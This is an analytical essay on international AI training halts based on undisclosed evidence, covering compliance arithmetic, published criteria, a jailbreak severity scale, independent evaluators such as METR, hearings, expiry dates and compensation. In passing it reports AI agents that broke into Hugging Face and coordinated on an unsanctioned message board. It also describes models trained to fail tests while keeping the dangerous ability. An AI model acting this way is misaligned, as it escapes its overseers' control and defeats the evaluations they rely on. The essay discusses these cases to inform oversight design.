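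Rivalry can affect compliance more than doubt about the evidence does. Suppose a country loses 40 by halting if its rival also halts, but 120 if the rival continues and takes the lead. With L = 100 and no political cost, a government that has seen perfect evidence complies in the first case but refuses in the second unless the penalty is at least 20. An issuer could therefore convince both Washington and Beijing that a model was dangerous and still fail to stop either, unless each could verify that the other's chips had stopped.

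## Can published reasons and criteria replace the evidence?

Washington and Beijing would still be rivals if every test result were public. But an issuer could partly answer the doubts of other governments and many developers, without publishing anything secret, by explaining what it was looking for, what it found and how sure it is.

### What an issuer can publish

An issuer can publish its criteria before it orders any halt. Developers can then run the same tests, and everyone can see whether the rule is reasonable. But no one can tell from the criteria alone whether a particular model met them.

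The issuer can state its conclusion on each criterion when it orders a halt. If it announces that a model exceeded the limit for hacking but not for biology, the developer can repeat the hacking test on its own copy. A government without the model can only check for consistency, such as whether the issuer stopped a Korean model at a score it allowed in an American one.

Published reasons explain how the facts support the conclusion. They might include which version of the model the testers used and why success in a simulation suggests danger outside it. Outside experts can look for gaps in this argument, such as the lack of human defenders in a simulated network, but they can't tell whether the stated facts are true.

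The issuer can also say how confident it is that the danger is real. In the earlier compliance model, with a loss of 100 if the danger is real, a government that would lose 40 by halting has reason to comply without a penalty only if it thinks the danger is at least 40% likely, and the threshold rises to 80% for a government that would lose 80. If the issuer announces 60%, only the government with less to lose has reason to comply, even if both trust the issuer completely. Admitting doubt can therefore reduce compliance among the governments that would lose most by halting, which tempts issuers to exaggerate. Outsiders could detect exaggeration by comparing many such statements with what turned out to be true, but a successful halt leaves little evidence of whether the danger was real.

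### Experiments on giving reasons

Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, has studied how much people want to know about official decisions. Her 2014 thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, covers five experiments in which she had people read about imaginary decisions and varied how openly officials had made them. The earliest, from 2011, found that openness could make a decision seem less legitimate. Across the five, this negative effect was most notable when decisions involved life and death.

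*When does transparency generate legitimacy* (2014), by de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, describes the experiment most relevant to secret evidence. Participants read that a school was adopting new rules of conduct. Some read the reasons for the rules, while others learned about the discussions that led to them. Reading the reasons raised acceptance, but learning about the discussions did not. The working paper, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, concludes that officials can gain a lot by carefully explaining a decision they took behind closed doors. Opening the meeting worked better than such an explanation only when the people in the meeting argued respectfully and rationally.

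This is encouraging for an issuer that can't disclose its evidence, but the improvement was in people's acceptance of the procedure. Peter Esaiasson, one of the experimenters, also led the 28 experiments in which procedures that seemed fairer did little to make people accept the decision itself. Participants also lost nothing under the school rules.

De Fine Licht later compared full openness with reasons given afterwards in several policy areas, with 1,032 participants, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014) argues that transparency helps less when a decision trades off human life or well-being. A halt could easily involve such a trade-off, since the model might help develop medicines as well as weapons. An issuer that explained how many expected deaths it would tolerate before halting a run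 might offend people whom a simpler explanation would have satisfied.

Other researchers have only partly reproduced the advantage of giving reasons. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about the national regulators for finance, education and health care. A control group read only a general description of one regulator. Everyone else also read that the regulator had given an offending institution a second chance, and later that it had punished the institution. Some learned nothing more about the punishment, while others also read how the regulator had reached the decision, why, or both.

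People who read about the decisions trusted the regulator more than the control group did. The effect was small (differences between the five groups explained about 2% of the variation in trust) and not significant for the financial regulator. Overall, reasons raised trust no more than the other kinds of information did (p = 0.55, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time). They had a clear advantage only for the education inspectorate (p = 0.016). With three regulators tested, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 5% of the time, so this is weak support for the Gothenburg finding.

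The study may have understated the benefit of giving reasons, because even participants who got no explanation of the punishment had already read what the institution did wrong and whom it harmed. A developer under a secret halt might not know that much. The education case was also the one in which participants thought the regulator's decision was hardest, which fits the idea that people want reasons most when they are inclined to object.

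The wider research is also inconclusive. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer found that most early studies showed hardly any effect of transparency on trust. Unlike the school experiment, a 2018 study cited by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that information about procedure increased trust in local government. An issuer can expect published reasons to help somewhat with the public, but nobody has measured their effect on people who must give up something valuable.

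### The UN's summaries of reasons

The UN's sanctions lists show how people with a great deal to lose respond to published reasons. In June 2008, Security Council resolution 1822 told the al-Qaeda sanctions committee to publish a "narrative summary of reasons" for each name on its list, including those already listed. Each summary gives the date of listing, the type of support for al-Qaeda that justified it, and a short account of what the person allegedly did and with whom.

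Most entries still lacked a full statement of the case, so the committee had to explain many decisions years after making them.

A summary of undisclosed evidence is useful to the accused only if it contains something he can disprove. In the 2013 Kadi ruling, judges rejected one allegation as too vague. Someone accused of funding extremists through unnamed companies can't show that he never owned them, but he can explain why he hired a particular manager if he is accused of that. The specific allegations against Kadi also failed, for lack of evidence. Their detail helped him expose the weakness of the case but could not make up for the missing evidence.

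Court records suggest that published reasons are not enough to satisfy listed people. Biersteker and van den Herik count thirteen legal challenges to UN sanctions concluded in court since 2017, all from people on lists other than the al-Qaeda list. The UN publishes reasons for listings on all of these lists, but only people on the al-Qaeda list can take their case to the Ombudsperson. The other lists held 61% of all names in 2025, so if challenges were proportional to the number of names, about five of the thirteen would have concerned the al-Qaeda list. Access to a reviewer probably explains part of the difference, although the al-Qaeda committee had also removed many of its weakest entries by then.

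Biersteker and van den Herik also want clear criteria for putting people on a list. The Security Council is reluctant to do the same for taking them off, because clear criteria could interfere with peace negotiations. An issuer might want the same freedom to bargain, but a developer can't work towards ending a halt if it doesn't know what would end it. Lutnick, for example, kept the right to reimpose controls on Anthropic's models "should circumstances change". The commentator Alberto, in *Fable is Back*, called this "essentially a description of AI as a technology". Circumstances in AI are always changing, so the condition gives a developer no guidance.

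### Thresholds in company policies

AI developers already publish criteria for their own conduct. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and South Korea's Naver. The main element of these policies is the capability threshold, the point at which a model's ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. One threshold in a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction.

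A developer would find it awkward to call a halt arbitrary if its model had crossed a threshold in the developer's own policy. But a threshold that uses a word like "significantly" leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of leading developers, acknowledges that thresholds for hacking can be hard to set and evaluate.

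Developers also haven't agreed on a baseline, meaning the existing tools or knowledge they compare a new model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this an open question. Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on the baseline, because a model that gives a novice far more help than a library does may give no more than last year's models did.

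### The jailbreak severity scale

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 led to more precise criteria, but for jailbreaks of finished models, not for training. Soon after the order ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic and its partners modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

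| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do this with existing tools | Even experts work much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public or very easy to find |

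The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

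By November the idea had wider industry support. The Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system of this kind, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Outside the industry, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed different axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works over long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could get hold of it. CNAS wanted the US government to do the scoring by reproducing each attack and trying it on other companies' models.

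Whether such a scale would have changed the June decision depends on how officials would have scored the capability gain. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so the gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. But Anthropic published those results on 30 June, more than two weeks after the order. If officials had scored the gain at one point instead of zero, they would also have counted the other axes. The technique had worked on several flaws, though turning the results into scripts took manual work. Discoverability would have been low while Amazon and the government kept the method confidential, but high by 15 June, because Katie Moussouris had made the wording public by then. Her disclosure would have raised the rating, even though it also made the order easier to judge.

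The scale probably wouldn't have stopped the order on 12 June. Officials could have raised the rating at their discretion, and the draft doesn't specify a level at which a government should intervene. The scale would have made more difference over the following days, because both sides would have known to test whether other models could do the same. Officials would then have had to accept Anthropic's comparison, challenge it, or say that they had evidence of something worse.

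The moving baseline would be a problem in a training halt. Suppose one developer releases a model that helps people make a virus. A second model with the same ability would score zero for capability gain because attackers could already use the first. But the second model would give them another source, which might be harder to shut down. An issuer that wants to stop an ability from spreading needs a baseline that doesn't change when someone releases a dangerous model.

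### A vague notice and a specific one

Suppose an imaginary agency stops a training run called K-7, at a company called K. The agency could publish this:

> The Agency has determined, from information available to it, that training run K-7 poses an unacceptable risk to international security. K must suspend the run and all related activity until further notice.

K can't tell what the agency is worried about, which other projects are "related", or what would end the halt. It can reply only that its work is safe. A more specific notice might read:

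> The Agency orders K to stop training run K-7 and not to start another run from its saved checkpoints. K may continue all other work. Under our published criterion for hacking, we halt a model that takes over a standard simulated company network, without human help, in at least 5 of 20 attempts. The K-7 checkpoint of 2 March succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts at one laboratory and 7 of 20 at another. It met none of our other criteria. We are almost certain of this result. We think it about 70% likely that the model could also take over a typical defended network. We are withholding the records of the attacks because they describe software flaws that nobody has repaired. We relied on no other secret material. The order ends after 60 days unless we renew it with new reasons. It ends sooner if K gives us a version that succeeds in fewer than 5 of 20 attempts.

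K now has a good deal to dispute, and an attacker or a rival developer also learns something.

| Detail | What K can contest | What someone seeking the ability learns |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint of 2 March | Whether this was the right version | How far training had got when the ability was already present |
| 9 and 7 successes in 20 | Whether K gets similar results | That current methods can produce such a model |
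| 70% for a defended network | Whether the simulation is realistic | That real attacks might work |
| Unrepaired flaws in the attack records | Whether the agency could release edited records | That there are flaws worth looking for |
| The condition for ending the halt | Whether a new version meets it | Which score to stay below |

People without access to the model can check the arithmetic. A model with a true success rate of only 10% would succeed at least five times in about 4% of such tests. If the two laboratories worked independently, it would do so at both about one time in 500. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the result, although both laboratories could have made the same mistake.

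A rival would benefit most from learning that the ability is achievable, which the vague notice may already suggest. The specific notice adds the field and rough timing but no method. Small details can still help attackers. Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an attack from a public report of a flaw or from its fix. If the order covered every run using a certain technique, the agency would have to name the technique or tell each developer privately whether it was affected.

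### How published criteria and reasons can fail

Developers can game a published test. K could train its model to fail at the standard simulation while leaving it able to attack other networks. The agency could keep the exact tasks secret and publish only their type and difficulty, but that would make the result harder for K to reproduce.

K could also exploit the sample notice's condition for ending the halt. If K reduced the model's true success rate from 40% to 30%, still above the 25% limit, the model would pass about 24% of tests by scoring below five. If K could submit it three times, the chance of at least one pass would be about 56%. Requiring fewer than 15 successes across all 60 attempts would reduce that chance to roughly 16%. Publishing the criteria lets critics find such loopholes before a developer uses them.

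An issuer can also decide first and find reasons later. American courts can refuse to accept late reasons, as the DJI ruling showed, but no court has that power over an international issuer. If the issuer published a hash of its internal finding on the day of the order, as Anthropic did for undisclosed software flaws, outsiders might be able to detect any later changes to it. They could not detect a finding that was dishonest from the start.

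Published reasons should be more persuasive when it is harder to write good ones for an unjustified order. The issuer in the earlier example halts 90 dangerous runs and 270 harmless ones, so 25% of its orders are justified. Suppose it can give convincing, specific reasons for all of its justified orders but only a third of the unjustified ones. Among orders with convincing reasons, 90 would be justified and 90 would not, so observers could put the chance of danger at 50%. A government that would lose 40 by halting would then comply without a penalty, whereas before it needed a penalty of 15. If the issuer can write equally convincing reasons for every order, the chance stays at 25%. Vague reasons shouldn't change the estimate either, because they are easy to write for any order.

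Participants in the school experiment had no way to check the reasons, so it can't show whether reasons help people tell good decisions from bad ones. False reasons might have gained just as much acceptance, so an issuer that cares only about acceptance might spend more on writing reasons than on testing.

Officials may also fear that an explanation will reveal how little they know. A judge found the Pentagon's two-page case against Xiaomi inadequate and blocked the restriction, and a vaguer document might have given the company less to attack. This fear gives an issuer reason to say little, but it is also why other governments should insist on specific reasons. An issuer that expects critics to examine its grounds may drop its weakest orders before announcing them, and so raise fewer false alarms.

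Some findings can't be explained this way. If the agency learned about K-7 from an employee who copied internal test results, publishing even the date of the checkpoint might identify the source. The agency could publish its criterion and its conclusion, but few of the facts that connect them. Governments would have to rely on the agency's record again, unless someone they trusted had seen the evidence.

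## Which procedures recover the most acceptance, and what do they cost?

An issuer that can't publish the facts behind a halt can still show them to someone other governments trust. It can also hear the developer's side, set an expiry date for the order, or pay for the losses. Nobody seems to have compared these procedures experimentally for a training halt, so the ratings below rest on evidence from sanctions, company disputes and treaties, and on some arithmetic.

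| Procedure | Whom it is most likely to persuade | Strength of the evidence | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy | Dangerous runs wrongly released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | Undecided governments, scientists | Moderate | Weeks to months | A few more people know the secret | Some |
| Chance to respond | The developer, courts | Moderate for catching mistakes, weak for obedience | Little, if the hearing follows the order | The developer learns part of the evidence | Few |
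| Reviewers chosen by rival states | Rival governments | Weak | Weeks to months | A rival's experts see the evidence | More, or all if a nominee follows orders |
| Automatic expiry | Host governments, developers | Weak to moderate | None | None | Any that the issuer fails to keep halted |
| Compensation | Commercial developers | Weak | None | None | None |

### What a trusted reviewer is worth

In the running example, the issuer halts 90 dangerous runs and 270 harmless ones, so a halted run has a 0.25 chance of being dangerous. A government that would lose 40 by halting therefore complies only if the penalty for refusing is at least 15.

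If a reviewer then sees all the evidence and confirms 95% of true findings and 20% of false ones, about 86 justified orders and 54 unjustified ones survive. A confirmed order therefore has a 0.61 chance of being justified, so the government complies without any penalty.

The government has to trust the reviewer, though. If it suspects that the reviewer passes 80% of false findings, it puts the chance of danger at only 0.28 and still needs a penalty of about 12 to make it halt. It will halt without a penalty only if it thinks the reviewer passes fewer than about 47% of false findings. For a government that would lose 80 by halting, that limit is about 8%. A reviewer who satisfies countries with small AI industries may therefore not satisfy the countries where most frontier training happens.

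The reviewer also rejects 5% of the true findings, which releases four or five of the 90 dangerous runs. At a loss of 100 each, the total loss is about 450. But the reviewer also lifts about 220 halts that would have caused a loss of 40 each, preventing more than 8,800 in losses. Review does more harm than good only if a dangerous run would do more than about 49 times as much harm as a halt, as people who fear human extinction believe. They might reasonably prefer an unreviewed order if everyone would obey it. If governments would ignore unreviewed orders, all 90 dangerous runs would continue, and a reviewer who releases five of them would be much better.

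### Letting rivals choose the reviewers

A government is more likely to trust a reviewer it has chosen. Suppose the issuer's leading members name one reviewer, a rival state names another, and a halt stands only if both confirm it. If each is as accurate as the reviewer above and their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Belief that the danger is real | Penalty needed if halting costs 40 | Penalty needed if halting costs 80 | Dangerous runs released, out of 90 |
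|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0.25 | 15 | 55 | 0 |
| One trusted reviewer | 0.61 | 0 | 19 | 4 or 5 |
| One distrusted reviewer | 0.28 | 12 | 52 | 4 or 5 |
| Two reviewers, both trusted | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | About 9 |
| Two reviewers, only one trusted | 0.65 | 0 | 15 | About 9 |

The bottom row describes a rival that thinks the other side's reviewer would approve almost anything. Approval from its own nominee is enough to convince it, and approval from the other reviewer adds very little.

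If one reviewer's rejection is enough to lift an order, a government can block every halt on its own companies by telling its nominee to reject all findings against them. The issuer could instead uphold an order unless both reviewers reject it. That would release hardly any dangerous runs, but the rival's belief would fall back to 0.28 if it learned only that the order stood. Publishing each reviewer's vote would solve this, because every government could then rely on the reviewer it trusts.

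Hostile governments have accepted panels of this kind. In 1981, after the hostage crisis, Iran and the United States set up a claims tribunal with three judges chosen by each government and three from other countries. Two Iranian judges attacked a Swedish colleague in 1984, but the tribunal still resolved thousands of claims. However, it dealt mostly with money owed for past events, and the settlement had set aside Iranian funds to pay successful American claimants. A nominee reviewing a training halt, by contrast, might see foreign intelligence that his own government badly wanted.

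If the evidence is a model's behaviour, a rival's experts might be able to test the model without taking away any secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe sealed areas on AI chips that run only code both sides have approved and reveal neither side's secrets. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attack by a determined government, and that most of the methods they survey need years of research. Giving foreign inspectors more access, such as entry to a data centre, can often make up for missing technology, but it reveals more secrets. Even a perfectly secure test can measure the model's behaviour poorly, because the science of evaluating models is still young.

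### Outside evaluators in AI companies

AI companies have recently begun trying something close to independent review. In his September essay, Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

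METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Amodei linked to METR's account when he called for a slowdown. An outside reviewer's report had thus helped to persuade the head of a rival company, who could not inspect OpenAI's systems himself. However, he was not hard to persuade, because his company already worked with METR and the findings embarrassed a competitor.

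Several companies have since made commitments. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator, among other controls. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In early December the six agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing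 their work.

METR's access to Anthropic is the furthest along. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms come from an Anthropic announcement quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site.

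On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, so a halt trigger set at 2 would have left the reviewers without a clear answer. An issuer should expect some reviews to be inconclusive and should decide beforehand whether a halt stands in that case.

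The public saw little of the basis for the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The reviewer of a halt could publish a similar table, so that outsiders would at least know what kind of evidence they were missing.

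METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its confidential report. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the confidential report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have given readers the wrong impression, and nobody could have discovered this from published reasons alone.

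### Are the evaluators independent?

Rival companies have reason to doubt that outside assessors are independent. Olson reports that many safety research groups employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free, and take money from funders worried about human extinction. Industry sceptics consider METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic disqualifying. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did use Anthropic's models for free.

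In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is therefore generous, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

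METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These disagreements make it unlikely that METR approves whatever it receives, but they don't show how often it misses errors.

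Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to hold no equity in the company. But most people with that expertise acquired it at an AI company or by working closely with one. A stricter rule would exclude many of them, making the panel more independent but easier to fool. METR warned after a 2025 review that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them, and a halted developer would have a strong incentive to do so.

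Reviewers friendly with the developer might let dangerous training runs continue, while reviewers preoccupied with catastrophe might confirm false findings of danger. METR's critics suspect it of both biases. A Chinese developer would probably care more that METR is American, so review by METR might reassure scientists and some Western governments but do very little to reassure Beijing.

Each additional reviewer also creates another place where the evidence could be stolen. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Intelligence services that share evidence with an issuer would want much better protection than a small nonprofit normally has.

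### Hearing the developer

A hearing is less burdensome than a review, and it can correct mistakes that a reviewer would miss, such as the Pentagon's false belief that Anthropic could alter installed Claude models. If replies from developers led the issuer to drop half of its false orders, 135 false orders would remain alongside the 90 justified ones. The chance that a given order reflected real danger would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, just enough for the government in the example to comply without a penalty.

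Other governments would have to know that the hearings affected decisions. An issuer could publish how many orders it has withdrawn or narrowed after hearing from developers, without revealing any evidence. If the number stayed at zero for years, people would conclude that the hearings were for show.

The hearing can take place two or three days after the order, since a pause that short does the developer little harm, whereas a hearing before the order gives a dishonest developer time to copy its model. Being heard afterwards may still improve the developer's opinion of the procedure, but the psychology experiments give little reason to expect that the developer will obey more willingly. The main value of a hearing is therefore probably in catching errors.

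The developer needs to know enough about the evidence to respond to it. A summary may be enough when the evidence consists of tests on the developer's own model. When the evidence came from an informant, even a summary might identify the informant, so the reviewer would have to question the developer without explaining why the questions mattered.

### Halting first and reviewing afterwards

Reviews are slow compared with training runs. The UN Ombudsperson takes more than ten months on average, and METR's review at Anthropic took eleven weeks. Narrower reviews can be faster. METR lists a three-week test in which one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Because even a narrow review can take weeks, the issuer of a halt has to decide whether the run should continue during the review.

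Let d be the chance that a real danger becomes irreversible during the review, for example because a spy steals the weights or the model escapes. With a 0.25 chance that the danger is real and a loss of 100 if it is, letting the run continue carries an expected loss of 25d. If a one-month pause carries a loss of 2, because the developer keeps its checkpoints and can resume, then halting before the review is better whenever d is above 8%. If the review takes eleven weeks and the loss from pausing grows in proportion, that loss is about 5 and d must exceed 20%, although d would also grow with a longer review.

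Halting before review therefore makes sense when a model already has the dangerous ability and staff are using it inside the company. If the finding is a forecast about a training run with months left, it makes more sense to review first.

A provisional halt is also easier to accept. The government that needs a penalty of 15 to obey an open-ended order would need at most 2 to obey a one-month halt, even if it saw no chance of disaster during the month. After a favourable review, it would obey the longer order without a penalty. But it has to believe that the halt will end on schedule. If it sees one chance in three that the issuer will keep renewing the halt until losses reach the full 40, the necessary penalty rises to about 6.

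### How a halt ends

An automatic end date makes the promise of a short halt believable, because the order lapses unless the issuer renews it. The UN's al-Qaeda sanctions had no such date, which was one of the main complaints about them.

Treaties offer little guidance on what should end a halt. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that names criteria for ending it. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave. Finke proposes that an agreement limiting AI training should last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

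Finke rates possible exit conditions by how well they capture the real risk, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed date scores high on verification but low on accuracy, since the danger may outlast it. Progress in AI safety scores high on accuracy but only medium on verification. These ratings are for a public limit on computation lasting years, not an order against one run. Undisclosed evidence strengthens the case for a fixed date, because outsiders can verify that a date has passed but not that a secret danger has.

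The drawback is that a dangerous run may resume by default. Members of the issuer might fail to agree on a renewal, or the developer's government might lobby one of them to refuse. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can also use the time to prepare to move faster afterwards. An issuer could reduce these risks by starting the renewal review well before the deadline and allowing one short extension if the reviewers have not finished.

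Finke would also let a state leave the whole agreement after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up. A right to leave makes joining less risky and may prevent secret violations. Because four months is longer than a 60-day halt, a government could not legally escape such a halt by giving notice when the order arrived.

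### Paying for mistaken halts

Review and hearings work mainly by changing what people believe, which has little effect on a developer that cares only about its own losses. The purely commercial developer in the earlier example needed a penalty of 70 to comply, even when it had perfect evidence. A payment of 70 would work equally well.

To win over the government in the main example by paying for every halt, the issuer would have to pay 15 for each of 360 orders, or 5,400 in all. Three-quarters of that money would go to harmless runs. Paying only for provisional halts that the reviewer later lifts would cost about 440, or 2 for each of roughly 220 halts. The issuer's members would then bear part of the cost of false alarms, which would give them a reason to insist on better evidence.

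Governments already commonly pay farmers for flocks they order killed because of bird flu, partly so that farmers have less reason to hide an outbreak. Compensating developers for a halted training run would be harder because an unfinished AI model, unlike a chicken, has no market price, and its value is largely a guess about the future. Developers would claim enormous losses, and the issuer of the halt would probably have to limit payment to the cost of idle chips and staff, which would not make up for a lead lost to a competitor.

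### When fair procedures don't help

A state that expects to lose its position to a rival if it halts may refuse even after the fairest review, and even if it is certain of the danger. Japan took part in negotiating the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the treaty's limits were public, but they allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan later gave notice and left. When North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, its stated reasons included hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. A better hearing at the IAEA is unlikely to have kept it in the treaty.

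Procedure can also delay enforcement. A developer that wants to keep training can demand more documents, object to each reviewer and appeal every ruling. A provisional halt removes most of the benefit of stalling, because the chips stay idle until the case ends. But a provisional halt also gives an issuer that wants to hurt the developer a reason to be slow, so both sides need deadlines.

A more serious danger is that a review can make a bad order look good. If governments think the reviewer passes 20% of false findings when it actually passes 80%, they put the chance of danger at 0.61 and obey, although the true chance is 0.28. The issuer then stops 216 harmless runs with hardly any resistance, and its compliance record looks excellent. Gyges fears something like this at Anthropic, and writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

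An issuer that wants compliance has an incentive to choose a lenient reviewer, much as a company may prefer a lenient auditor. Someone else should therefore appoint the reviewers and test them from time to time. A testing body could mix invented cases with known answers among the real ones and publish how many the reviewers got wrong. Governments could then use a measured error rate in the calculation instead of a guess. The tests would take some of the reviewers' time and presumably reduce their goodwill somewhat.
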